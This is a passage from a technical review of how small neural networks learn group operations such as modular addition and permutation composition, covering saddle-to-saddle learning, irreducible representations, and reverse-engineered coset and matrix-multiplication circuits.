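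The exceptions depend on the architecture. In narrow networks, many neurons had a visible second frequency, which faded as width increased. A few neurons had half-integer frequencies, which are not irreps of the cyclic group because the wave does not return to its starting value after p steps. In transformers, neurons beyond the first layer often contained waves in the sum a + b, or mixtures of these with waves in a and b separately. These neurons already carry part of the answer rather than detecting a feature of the inputs.

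For composite moduli, some frequencies were more common than others. With modulus 66, the more common ones shared a factor with 66. A wave of frequency 11, for example, takes the same value on all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. McCracken and colleagues see this as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. On their account, neurons at other frequencies do something similar with groups of numbers that are close together on the circle for that frequency. Symmetry allows this difference between frequencies, because multiplying by m cannot turn frequency 11 into frequency 1 when the modulus is 66. Tian's energy does not predict it, because with the squared activation every frequency except the alternating wave has the same height.

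The largest discrepancy is in the number of frequencies. A one-layer perceptron with one-hot inputs learns all of the roughly p/2 frequencies, as the margin theorem predicts for the squared activation. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, which grows only logarithmically with the modulus p. McCracken and colleagues give a partly heuristic argument that about ln p frequencies are enough. If the frequencies are random and contribute equally, that many have an even chance of putting the right answer's score ahead of every other answer's by at least 15 per cent of the right answer's score. For p = 89 this means four or five frequencies, which agrees with their experiments.

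The argument shows why a few frequencies suffice, but in the same model adding more would still increase the margin. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the number of frequencies drops. One possible explanation is that a shared embedding links the neurons, which the analyses of early training treat as independent. A frequency that grows early in the embedding becomes easier for every neuron to use, so the competition that He and colleagues found within single neurons could spread to the whole network.

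## Learning one irreducible representation at a time

With one-hot inputs, all frequencies in modular addition are equally strong, and the initial weights determine which one a neuron learns. If the inputs come from an encoding in which some frequencies are stronger than others, theory predicts that the network learns them one at a time, from strongest to weakest, with a plateau in the loss after each. During each plateau the weights are close to a saddle point of the loss, so researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

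### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, approximate this kind of training by a procedure that alternates between two stages. It applies to two-layer networks that start from very small weights and follow gradient flow on the squared error, with an activation function that satisfies σ(0) = 0. Let θ be the list of all the weights into and out of a neuron, and f(x; θ) the neuron's contribution to the output. A neuron is dormant while its weights are close to zero and active once they have reached ordinary size. The procedure runs as follows:

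1. All neurons start dormant. The residual r(x), the part of the target that the network does not yet reproduce, is the whole target.
2. Each dormant neuron climbs its utility U(θ), which is the inner product of f(x; θ) and r(x), averaged over the inputs. The weights turn towards a direction of high utility and also grow, faster if the utility is higher.
3. The first dormant neuron whose weights reach length 1 becomes active.
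4. The active neurons together minimise the loss, which drops quickly. The dormant neurons hardly move during this time.
5. The remaining error is the new residual. It gives the dormant neurons a new utility, and the procedure returns to step 2, unless no neuron is left or the loss has reached a local minimum.

An active neuron can also shrink back towards zero in step 4 and become dormant again. As in Tian's analysis of early training, dormant neurons do not affect one another. For one-hot inputs, before any neuron has activated, the utility with the best outgoing weights is proportional to the square root of Tian's energy.

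The waiting time depends on κ, the lowest power of the weights that appears in the utility. The length of a dormant neuron's weights obeys

d‖θ‖/dt = κ ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U(θ/‖θ‖).

This gives the escape-time law for a product of two weights when κ = 2, and for a product of three weights when κ = 3, the value for the squared activation.

Every stop is a critical point, assuming that the dormant neurons' weights are exactly zero and the active neurons alone are at a minimum of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a dormant neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, which is σ(0) = 0. The slope with respect to its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, which are also zero. With the squared activation, symmetric criticality gives the same result, because flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights leaves the output unchanged, and the fixed subspace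 of this flip is where those weights are zero.

The point is a saddle if some dormant neuron could have positive utility. Giving that neuron small weights θ changes the loss by −U(θ) to leading order. Reversing its outgoing weights reverses the sign of U, so the loss falls for one choice of sign and rises for the other. If κ = 3, this change is third order, so the saddle is degenerate.

Kunin and colleagues proved that, for diagonal linear networks, the procedure reproduces gradient flow exactly in the limit of vanishing initial weights. In these networks, each coefficient of a linear function is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight example. There is no such proof for two-layer networks in general. For modular addition, the evidence that the approximation is accurate comes from simulation.

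### Three frequencies modulo 20

Kunin and colleagues give the frequencies different strengths by encoding 0 as a fixed list x of p numbers and each number a as x shifted cyclically by a places. The network receives the lists for a and b and must output the list for a + b. One-hot encoding is the special case in which x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network has squared activations and trains on the full table, so the relabelling symmetry is exact. The entries of x sum to zero.

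Let x̂_k be the Fourier coefficient of x at frequency k. The utility at the start of training is a sum of separate terms, one for each frequency. A neuron of length 1 whose incoming and outgoing weights are all cosine waves of frequency k can reach a utility of

√(2/(27p³)) |x̂_k|³.

The cube arises because the encoding enters three times, through the two inputs and the target. The phases must satisfy φ + χ = ψ + (phase of x̂_k), where φ and χ belong to the incoming waves and ψ to the outgoing one. With one-hot encoding the last term is zero, leaving φ + χ = ψ, the relation found in networks trained on one-hot inputs.

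Once neurons of frequency k are active, six are enough to reproduce that frequency's part of the target exactly. This lowers the loss by |x̂_k|²/p and removes the frequency from the residual. Neurons of different frequencies do not interfere, because their outgoing waves are orthogonal.

In the published example, p = 20 and the encoding is

x(c) = cos(2πc/20) + ½ cos(2π·3c/20) + ¼ cos(2π·5c/20),

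with Fourier coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The initial loss is (10² + 5² + 2.5²)/20 = 6.5625, and the theory predicts the following stops:

| Frequencies learned | Predicted loss | Share of the initial loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5625 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5625 | 24% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3125 | 5% |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | 0% |

Halving a frequency's coefficient divides its maximum utility by eight. Neurons that start at the same size and are already aligned with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 therefore have activation times in the ratio 1:8:64.

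Kunin and colleagues trained a network of 18 neurons on this task. It learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and the strength of each frequency in its output closely followed the curve their procedure produced from the same initial weights. By the end, the neurons had formed three groups, one for each frequency, with different phases within each group. Kunin and colleagues show the agreement as overlaid curves and don't give measured loss values to compare with those in the table.

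The formulas predict the loss levels better than the times. They give only a lower bound on each waiting time, because they assume that neurons align immediately. As the initial weights shrink, the fraction of the wait spent on alignment goes to zero when κ = 2 but stays fixed when κ = 3. The calculation of the loss levels also assumes that all the neurons needed for a frequency activate together, although the procedure activates them one at a time.

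### Sequences over any finite group

Marchetti and colleagues extended this analysis from sums of two numbers to products of m elements of any finite group. The network receives encodings of g₁, …, g_m and is trained to output the encoding of g₁g₂⋯g_m, using the squared error averaged over all sequences as the loss. As before, each element's encoding permutes the entries of a fixed list x, now according to the group's regular representation.

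As in modular addition, one input alone carries no information about the answer, so no linear network can solve this task if the entries of x sum to zero. Marchetti and colleagues use a polynomial activation function of degree m. In its expansion, only the term that multiplies all m inputs together contributes to the utility.

For each irrep ρ, of dimension d, the Fourier coefficient of the encoding is a d × d matrix x̂(ρ). Let ‖x̂(ρ)‖ be the largest factor by which this matrix stretches a vector. Marchetti and colleagues proved that, of the irreps not yet learned, the one that offers the highest utility is the one with the largest value of

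‖x̂(ρ)‖^(m+1) / (Cd)^((m−1)/2).

Here C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for a complex one, which the network learns together with its conjugate. For modular addition with p odd and m = 2, every nonzero frequency has C = 2 and d = 1, so the learning order depends only on |x̂_k|³, as before.

With one-hot encoding, x̂(ρ) is the identity matrix for every irrep, so the numerator is always 1 and the encoding no longer favours any irrep. When p is odd, all the non-zero frequencies tie. For even p, the alternating wave is real and has an advantage of √2 for m = 2, which agrees with its doubled energy in Tian's analysis.

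In non-commutative groups, an irrep's dimension still affects when it is learned, even with one-hot encoding. The symmetry group of the triangle has a one-dimensional sign irrep, which is +1 for rotations and −1 for reflections, and a two-dimensional irrep. The formula favours the sign irrep by a factor of 2^((m−1)/2), which is 1.4 for two elements and 4 for five. In experiments with one-hot encoding (centred so that its entries sum to zero), the network learned the sign irrep first, and the gap before it learned the two-dimensional irrep widened as m increased from 2 to 5. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the scale of the initial weights also changed, from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻³.

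At the stop between the two irreps, the network's output distinguishes rotations from reflections, but not one rotation from another or one reflection from another. Weights that use only the sign irrep do not change when the inputs and outputs are relabelled by rotations, so this saddle lies in the fixed subspace of the rotations. Learning the two-dimensional irrep breaks that symmetry.

The theorem describes the best direction for a dormant neuron. Extending it to a complete account of training requires assuming that neurons stay within their irrep while the loss drops. Kunin and colleagues proved this for modular addition with two inputs. For general groups and sequences, Marchetti and colleagues proved it only for a simplified network that keeps the product of all the inputs and discards the other terms. They also measured how much of each neuron's weight lay in its strongest irrep. With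 smaller initial weights, each neuron's weight became more concentrated in one irrep and stayed there, and learning was more clearly stepwise.

The clean staircases also depend on the choice of encoding. Networks tend to learn irreps of similar strength at the same time, so Marchetti and colleagues spaced the strengths widely. They also made the low-dimensional irreps much stronger than the others. The networks sometimes did not learn irreps with very small coefficients.

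Changing the activation function gave a more independent test of the mechanism. A smooth activation can supply the product of m inputs if its Taylor series at zero has a term of degree m. The series for tanh has a cubic term but no quadratic one, while the series for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a quadratic term but no cubic one. On cyclic groups, tanh with m = 3 and GeLU with m = 2 behaved much like the polynomial networks, while tanh with m = 2 and GeLU with m = 3 seemed to learn several frequencies at the same time. ReLU, which has no Taylor series at zero, also behaved like the polynomial networks.

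### Width and depth

A two-layer network has to extract the product of all its inputs from neurons that can only apply a function to a weighted sum. For two inputs with the squared activation, two neurons are enough, since

z₁z₂ = ¼ [(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²].

With activation zᵐ, 2^(m−1) neurons can compute the product of m inputs, and an earlier algebraic theorem shows that fewer cannot. For the cyclic group, Marchetti and colleagues constructed exact solutions with (m + 1)2^(m−1) neurons per frequency, which is 6 for two inputs and 224 for six. A group of 22 elements with sequences of length six takes 2,464 neurons in total.

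They compared this formula with 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups of 2 to 22 elements, using networks of width 18 to 378 and sequences of two to six elements. The widths at which training succeeded were consistent with the predicted scaling. Some narrower networks still reached a low loss through partial solutions.

Deeper networks can avoid the exponential width because group multiplication is associative. If a two-layer network can multiply two elements, a recurrent network can reuse that network's weights at every step to multiply the product so far by the next element. This requires a width of order |G|^(3/2), where |G| is the number of group elements, regardless of the sequence's length. A deep feedforward network can instead multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, so eight elements need only three hidden layers.

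In both constructions, each irrep passes through the network separately. Marchetti and colleagues chose these weights by hand and did not prove that training finds them. They also trained recurrent networks to add pairs of numbers under modular addition. These networks learned the irreps one at a time, and the matrix that carries information from one step to the next became approximately block-diagonal, with one block per irrep, as in the construction. This is limited evidence that gradient descent can find such solutions.

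### When chance decides the order

The utility can have local maxima at frequencies other than the strongest. Kunin and colleagues incorrectly state that it has none, which would mean that almost every dormant neuron aligns with the strongest frequency first. For a neuron with aligned phases and its weight divided equally among its two incoming waves and its outgoing wave, the utility is proportional to the sum of |x̂_k|³ C_k^(3/2) over the frequencies, where C_k is the share of the neuron's squared length in frequency k. If the neuron is entirely in frequency 3, moving a small share δ to frequency 1 reduces the frequency 3 term by about (3/2)δ|x̂₃|³ and increases the frequency 1 term by only δ^(3/2)|x̂₁|³. For small enough δ the reduction is larger, so frequency 3 is a local maximum, even though frequency 1 has a higher one.

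In the modulus-20 example, such a neuron moves towards frequency 3 instead of frequency 1 if its frequency-1 wave starts less than one eighth as large as its frequency-3 wave. Some neurons can therefore move towards a weaker frequency from the beginning. These neurons usually grow much more slowly, so the predicted order can still hold, but it is no longer guaranteed, even with smaller initial weights.

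Comparing products of two and three weights shows why. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and its weights start at ε, while another has strength 0.9 and its weights start at 2ε. With products of two weights, the waits before the features are learned are about ln(1/ε) and ln(1/(2ε))/0.9. For ε = 0.01 they are 4.6 and 4.3, so the weaker feature is learned first because its weights start larger. For ε = 10⁻⁶ they are 13.8 and 14.6, so the stronger feature is learned first. With products of three weights, the waits are 1/ε and 1/(1.8ε), so the weaker feature is learned first for every ε.

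*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, in the limit of small initial weights, a two-layer linear network learns the singular modes of the input-output relation from strongest to weakest. At each saddle, the network computes the best approximation that uses only the modes learned so far.

Marchetti and colleagues recover some of this predictability by changing the training rule. Unlike ordinary gradient flow, their rule gives each neuron a higher learning rate when its weights are smaller, which makes dormant neurons grow exponentially despite the higher power. A head start then matters only logarithmically, and the strongest irrep activates first as long as at least one neuron has aligned with it.

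*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) determines what ordinary gradient flow does in a closely related model. Each hidden unit multiplies three weights, one chosen by the first input, one by the second and one by the answer, and the network adds up these products. If the target splits into orthogonal parts, each of which a single unit can represent, every pairing of a unit with a part has a "clock", the time the unit would take to learn that part if nothing else were present. This time is inversely proportional to the size of the part and also depends on the unit's random initial weights.

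The clocks run out one after another. When a clock runs out, its unit learns the corresponding part, unless the unit has already learned another part or another unit has already learned this one. Yarotsky and colleagues proved that, for almost every random draw, gradient flow converges to exactly this sequence as the initial weights shrink. This confirms saddle-to-saddle learning through every step, but it also means that size alone doesn't determine which parts are learned or in what order. Larger parts have an advantage, but a smaller one may be learned first, and a network with too few units may never learn some of the largest parts.

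One-hot modular addition fits this theory exactly if the weights are complex numbers. Its p frequencies then have equal size, so the network learns them in a purely random order, but the loss curve becomes predictable when p is large. If there are as many units as frequencies, the remaining fraction of the loss is 1/(1 + s), where s is the average number of clocks per unit that have run out. Yarotsky and colleagues found close agreement with this prediction in a simulation with p = 128.

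The drop also becomes sharper as p grows. It comes after a wait of about √3/(σ√(p ln p)), where σ is the scale of the initial weights, and is shorter than that wait by a factor of order ln p. A large network can therefore show one plateau and one drop even though it learns its frequencies one at a time.

With real weights, the cosine and sine of a frequency form a block that takes three units to represent. One unit can at best reduce the squared error to ¾ of the block's squared size, and two units can get arbitrarily close to ¼. These fractions match a run with p = 5 and seven units, in which each non-zero frequency produced three drops, of about 10, 20 and 10 per cent of the initial loss. The drops for the two frequencies were interleaved, so the network started learning one before it had finished learning the other. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that this is typical but have not proved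 it. Kunin and colleagues assume that all the neurons for a frequency activate together, so their calculation has no such intermediate stages.

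## Non-commutative groups: predicted features and reverse-engineered networks

In modular addition, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and a neuron that has specialised in one frequency has only its phases left to adjust. In a non-commutative group, some irreps consist of larger matrices, so a neuron that has specialised in one irrep can still take many forms within it. Recent theory predicts which form the neuron takes after training. Other researchers had already reverse-engineered networks trained on such groups, so their findings can be used to test the theory.

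### The permutations of five objects

Most of this work uses S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The product ab means applying b first and then a. S₅ has seven irreps. These include the trivial irrep and the sign irrep, which maps a permutation to +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard irrep acts on lists of five numbers that sum to zero and has dimension 4. Multiplying its matrices by the sign gives a second irrep of dimension 4. The other three have dimensions 5, 5 and 6.

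A neuron has one incoming weight for each of the 120 possible first inputs. The Fourier transform for S₅ turns these weights into one matrix per irrep, with a single entry for the sign irrep, 16 for the standard irrep and 36 for the largest. A neuron that specialises in the standard irrep therefore still has 16 numbers to determine.

Tian's theorem on the energy function, which a neuron's weights climb early in training, covers every finite group when the activation is squared. In a real irrep of dimension d, the local maxima have height M/8d, where M is the number of group elements. All the irreps of S₅ are real, so the heights are 15 for the sign irrep, 3.75 for the two of dimension 4, 3 for the two of dimension 5 and 2.5 for the one of dimension 6. (The factor of 2 missing from the modular-addition formula is missing here too. Restoring it multiplies every height by four and leaves the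 ratios alone.)

The energy therefore favours low-dimensional irreps, but the sign irrep cannot solve the task alone because it only determines whether the answer is an even or an odd permutation, which leaves 60 candidates. The other non-trivial irreps of S₅ are all faithful, meaning that each assigns a different matrix to every permutation, so any one of them is enough in principle.

### A theorem for every finite group

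In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He and colleagues extend their analysis of modular addition to all finite groups. They consider a two-layer network with squared activations, trained on the group's full multiplication table with cross-entropy loss. Each neuron has weights u(a) for the first input, v(b) for the second and q(c) for the answer, and its output is q(c)(u(a) + v(b))² times a small scale factor. Training has two stages. In the first, the scale factor is constant and the three weight vectors each have length 1, so only their directions change. In the second, only the scale factor changes.

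While the outputs are small, the loss is approximately a constant minus one term per neuron, as in modular addition. Each neuron then independently climbs

Ω = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(q̂_ρ* v̂_ρ û_ρ).

The sum runs over the non-trivial irreps ρ, d_ρ is the dimension of ρ, the hats denote matrices of Fourier coefficients, and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Apart from the constant parts of the weights, Ω is the average of q(ab)u(a)v(b) over the table. Up to a constant, Ω is again the square root of Tian's energy when q is the best choice for given u and v.

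He and colleagues proved that, for almost every random start, each neuron converges to a single non-trivial irrep, or to an irrep and its complex conjugate if the two differ. Within that irrep, all three coefficient matrices have rank one, and they are aligned across the layers. Up to positive factors,

q̂ = v̂û, û = v̂*q̂ and v̂ = q̂û*.

For a commutative group these matrices are single complex numbers, and the relations reduce to the phase rule φ + χ = ψ.

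For a real irrep, rank one and alignment together mean that there are three unit vectors x, y and z such that, up to positive factors,

u(a) = xᵀρ(a)y, v(b) = yᵀρ(b)z and q(c) = xᵀρ(c)z.

The left weights are one entry of the matrix ρ(a), in a suitable basis, and the right weights are one entry of ρ(b). The two share the vector y, just as the entries multiplied together in a matrix product share an index. Summing u(a)v(b) over d perpendicular choices of y gives xᵀρ(a)ρ(b)z = xᵀρ(ab)z. Weighting this by q(c) and also summing over x and z gives answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c)ᵀ), which is highest at c = ab.

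Two neurons with squared activations can produce each product u(a)v(b), and reversing z turns the first neuron into the second. It therefore takes only 2d³ neurons of the predicted form to solve the whole task using a faithful irrep of dimension d, or 128 for the standard irrep of S₅. The theorem concerns one neuron at a time, so it does not guarantee that training spreads the vectors x, y and z this evenly.

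Symmetric criticality locates the same points. Within each irrep, replacing û by QûRᵀ, v̂ by Pv̂Qᵀ and q̂ by Pq̂Rᵀ leaves Ω unchanged for any orthogonal matrices P, Q and R. Some of these transformations keep x, y and z fixed in one chosen irrep, whatever they do in the others. The only weights that all transformations of this kind leave unchanged have the form above, apart from the sizes and signs of u, v and q. With all lengths fixed at 1, only a few isolated points remain, so each must be a critical point of Ω. This symmetry is much larger than the relabelling symmetry of the task and depends on the squared activation.

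### Ruling out the other critical points

Ω has many other critical points, so most of the proof consists of showing that training almost never ends at them. Because Ω is a polynomial on a closed and bounded set, gradient flow always converges to a single critical point instead of drifting along a set of them. He and colleagues sort the possible endpoints into five cases:

| Ω at the critical point | Weights | Outcome |
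|---|---|---|
| Negative | Any | Almost no start leads here |
| Zero | Constant lists | Almost no start leads here |
| Zero | At least one non-trivial irrep present | Strict saddle |
| Positive | Several irreps, or one with rank above one | Strict saddle |
| Positive | One irrep, rank one | Training ends here |

The two cases at the top depend on how the sizes of û, v̂ and q̂ differ. For every irrep, the difference between the squared sizes of û and v̂ changes at a rate proportional to −Ω times itself, as does the difference for û and q̂. If Ω stayed negative, any initial difference would grow exponentially, which is impossible when the lengths are fixed. If the weights ended as constants with Ω = 0, then Ω could never have been positive, since it only increases. The differences therefore could not have shrunk, but this ending requires them to be zero in every non-trivial irrep. Both endings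 therefore require the sizes to match exactly at the start, which has zero probability with random weights.

The saddles with positive Ω are mixtures. Suppose a neuron uses two directions within one irrep, with sizes s₁ and s₂ in all three weight lists. Then Ω is proportional to s₁³ + s₂³, while s₁² + s₂² is fixed. Equal sizes give only 71 per cent of what a single direction gives, and shifting weight towards either direction increases Ω. In general, a critical point with positive Ω that has rank r_ρ in each real irrep ρ has

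Ω proportional to 1/√(Σ_ρ r_ρ d_ρ).

In S₅, if the sign irrep alone has Ω = 1, one direction of the standard irrep has Ω = 0.50. A mixture of the two has 0.45, less than either alone, and all four directions of the standard irrep together have 0.25.

At each mixture, Ω has positive curvature in some direction, so the approximate loss has negative curvature in that direction. He and colleagues found that one such curvature equals Ω. With time rescaled to remove constant factors, a displacement of size δ in the corresponding direction grows to order 1 after a time of about ln(1/δ)/Ω.

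To show that training avoids these saddles, they adapted an argument that earlier researchers used for gradient descent with finite steps. Near a strict saddle, the starting points from which gradient flow stays nearby forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, so they have zero volume. Any path that converges to the saddle must eventually enter this surface, so running the flow backwards from it gives all the starting points that lead to the saddle, and these still have zero volume. The saddles of Ω form continuous families, but countably many neighbourhoods cover them all, so the starting points that lead to any of them also have zero total volume.

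This rules out staying at a saddle forever but doesn't limit how long training can spend near one. The saddles in the proof are also mixtures within a single neuron whose weights have fixed length, whereas in saddle-to-saddle learning the whole network stalls near a saddle.

The convergence proof applies to the approximate loss. He and colleagues bound the distance between the approximate path and the true one, but the bound grows with time. Halving the scale factor doubles the time features take to form, but it also halves the bound on the squared distance at the end of that time.

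### Experiments with 21 and 24 elements

For their main test, He and colleagues used a non-commutative group of 21 elements. It has three irreps of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3, so it includes both matrix-valued irreps and pairs of complex conjugates. After the first stage, each of the 20 neurons shown had nearly all its weight in one conjugate pair. The ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest fell towards zero, as it should for rank-one matrices, and the alignment between layers approached its maximum. Accuracy reached 100 per cent.

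They also proved that the loss falls to any level ε in the second stage after a time of order |G|/ε, if the network is wide enough and the right answer already has the highest score on every input. They proved that the second condition holds for commutative groups in which every non-trivial irrep differs from its conjugate, but for other groups the evidence for it is experimental. In their runs, the loss stayed almost flat during the first stage and then dropped sharply. The frozen scale factor kept the loss high during the first stage whatever the neurons had learned, so the plateau is not evidence of a saddle.

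Another experiment contradicts the idea that neurons tend to end up in the irreps with the highest energy. In a wide network trained on the 24 permutations of four objects, more neurons ended up in the high-dimensional irreps than in the low-dimensional ones. He and colleagues attribute this to the starting weights. On average, an irrep of dimension d contains a share d²/|G| of the squared length of a random list of weights. For S₅, this share is less than 1 per cent for the sign irrep and 30 per cent for the irrep of dimension 6. The share overstates the advantage of high-dimensional irreps, because it is spread over d² matrix entries and only one direction survives.

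### Matrix multiplication in trained networks

Three years before this theorem, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, reverse-engineered networks trained on S₅ and six other groups. Their main network had 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the two inputs. The S₅ networks fitted their training data early and generalised to the rest of the multiplication table much later.

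Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such a network represents its inputs by the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹).

The trace of a group element's matrix is called its character. For a faithful irrep, only the identity has the highest character, so the score is highest only at c = ab. For the cyclic group, this is the cosine score of the "clock" method, apart from a factor of 2. In the standard irrep of S₅, the character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The score of c is therefore the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus 1. It is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

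In the main network, the characters of the sign and standard irreps together accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the scores. Discarding everything else reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. Seven neurons used only the sign irrep, 119 used only the standard irrep, and two were always inactive. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard irrep's ρ(ab) raised the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.6, while removing the corresponding part for the sign irrep raised it only to 0.0009.

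The multiplication step was less clear. ρ(ab) explained only 11 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons' activity, and ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) together left 12 per cent unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons multiply one-dimensional irreps. They suspected that the unexplained part was a by-product of using a single layer to multiply larger matrices.

### Cosets and causal tests

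In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They focused on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, and on their cosets, the sets obtained by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup of S₅, and the 24 that send object 5 to position 1 form one of its cosets.

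In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, more than 99 per cent of neurons had incoming weights that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than over the whole group. Most were almost exactly constant within each coset. Removing all the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

Their typical neuron corresponds to a pair of positions (i, j). The left weight takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 on the five cosets of one subgroup, and the right weight takes the opposite values on the cosets of another. The two weights sum to zero exactly when the product ab sends j to i, so a positive sum rules out the answers that send j to i. On this account, the network does not multiply matrices, and its scores resemble characters only because it counts the cosets that c and ab share.

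Stander and colleagues then altered the trained S₅ networks to see whether they would break as predicted:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.8 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input's contribution | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs of both contributions | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
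| Add random noise of standard deviation 1 before the ReLU | 97.8% | 0.0017 |

They considered the improvement with the absolute value especially hard to explain by matrix multiplication. They also pointed out that S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, so the two descriptions cannot be equivalent. The outgoing weights gave further support, with an average correlation of 81 per cent between two neurons tied to the same coset and almost none between neurons tied only to subgroups of the same type.

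These tests show that the coset structure matters, but they do not rule out other explanations. Swapping the embeddings should damage any network that has learned a non-commutative product. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also preserved accuracy in modular-addition networks that He and colleagues explained through Fourier waves.

### A circuit that fits both descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each neuron in their S₅ networks used a single irrep and was constant on cosets. Together, these two properties imply that the weights have the form xᵀρ(a)y, where at least one of the vectors x and y belongs to a finite set that the group's matrices permute. For the standard irrep, the smallest such set has five vectors, one for each object that S₅ permutes.

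A complete circuit for this set has 25 neurons, one for each pair (i, j), and all of them share a single list t of five numbers that sum to zero. Write a(k) for the position to which a sends object k. The neuron for (i, j) then has

- left weight t at position a⁻¹(i),
- right weight −t at position b(j),
- outgoing weight −4/5 if c sends j to i, and +1/5 otherwise.

If the five numbers are all different, the two incoming weights cancel exactly when ab sends j to i, as in Stander and colleagues' example. Adding up the 25 neurons gives answer c the score

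constant − Σ_j max(0, t at a⁻¹(c(j)) − t at b(j)).

For c = ab, every term in the sum is zero. For any other c, the five differences add up to zero because each side takes every value in the list t once, but they are not all zero. At least one is therefore positive and lowers the score, so c = ab always has the highest score.

The circuit also explains the result with the absolute value. The ReLU of x equals x/2 + |x|/2. As in modular addition, the linear term x/2 doesn't affect the comparison between answers, here because the differences add up to zero. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles every gap between scores, which roughly squares a small loss. This would reduce the loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹² or somewhat less, and Stander and colleagues measured 3.7 × 10⁻¹³.

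Apart from a minus sign on z, these weights also have the form in He and colleagues' theorem, with y equal to t and with x and z taken from the five vectors. Because Wu and colleagues found this pattern in ReLU networks before the theorem existed, it is better evidence for rank-one alignment than experiments that reproduce the theorem's assumptions. The theorem does not explain why x and z come from a finite set, because with the squared activation any unit vectors give the same Ω.

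The idealised circuit has 14,400 of the full table's relabelling symmetries, those that multiply a on the left and b on the right, if one also permutes the neurons. For instance, multiplying a and c on the left by the same permutation g moves the neuron for (i, j) to the place of the neuron for (g(i), j). Replacing a with ah⁻¹ and b with hb also preserves the table, but it permutes the list t and so changes the circuit. Twelve numbers determine any weights that have the 14,400 symmetries: five for the left weights, five for the right weights and two for the outgoing weights. On the full table, symmetric criticality would therefore reduce the search for critical points of this type from 9,000 weights to 12 numbers.

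To measure how well the circuit describes real networks, Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. For each trained network, they constructed an idealised version that follows the circuit exactly. Because the idealised version is symmetric, running it on one input determines the margin of the right answer on every input. They also bounded how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this bound, the real network must be correct.

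In 45 of 100 S₅ networks, the method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. It took about a third as long as checking all inputs. For roughly half the networks it gave no useful guarantee, and the average guaranteed accuracy across all 100 was 50 per cent. The same method applied to the coset description alone gave a lower bound of zero for every network. The coset description is correct, but it leaves too much about the weights undetermined to establish that the network works.

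Many of the failures occurred because neurons that should have shared the same list t did not, or because some pairs (i, j) had no neuron. Networks with inconsistent lists had a higher loss and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training had ended in a worse local minimum. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results changed in the same directions, so passing such tests is weak evidence for any particular circuit.

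### Which irreps appear, and when

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only in their random seeds, and counted how many had learned each irrep:

| Irrep | Dimension | Energy (M/8d) | Share of random starting weights | Frequency in 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 15 | 0.8% | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | 3.75 | 13% | Among the two most common |
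| Standard × sign | 4 | 3.75 | 13% | Less common |
| Two others | 5 | 3 | 21% each | Less common |
| Largest | 6 | 2.5 | 30% | Never |

Most networks learned two irreps, usually the sign and the standard one, but the selection varied between seeds. The energy accounts for the two ends of the table. The starting weights would instead favour the irrep of dimension 6, which no network learned. This seems to contradict the experiment with four objects, partly because He and colleagues counted neurons, while Chughtai and colleagues counted networks in which an irrep contributed to the output. By number of neurons, a larger irrep also dominated the main S₅ network, which had 119 neurons for the standard irrep and seven for the sign.

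The standard irrep was more common than its product with the sign, although the two are exactly equivalent in the theory with squared activations and the full table. Multiplying u, v and q by the sign exchanges them and leaves Ω unchanged, because the sign of ab is the sign of a times the sign of b. Neither the energy nor the starting weights can therefore explain the difference in frequency, which must come from something outside that theory, such as the ReLU or the missing part of the table. Efficiency does not explain it either, since Chughtai and colleagues report that the product irrep performs better for the same total weight.

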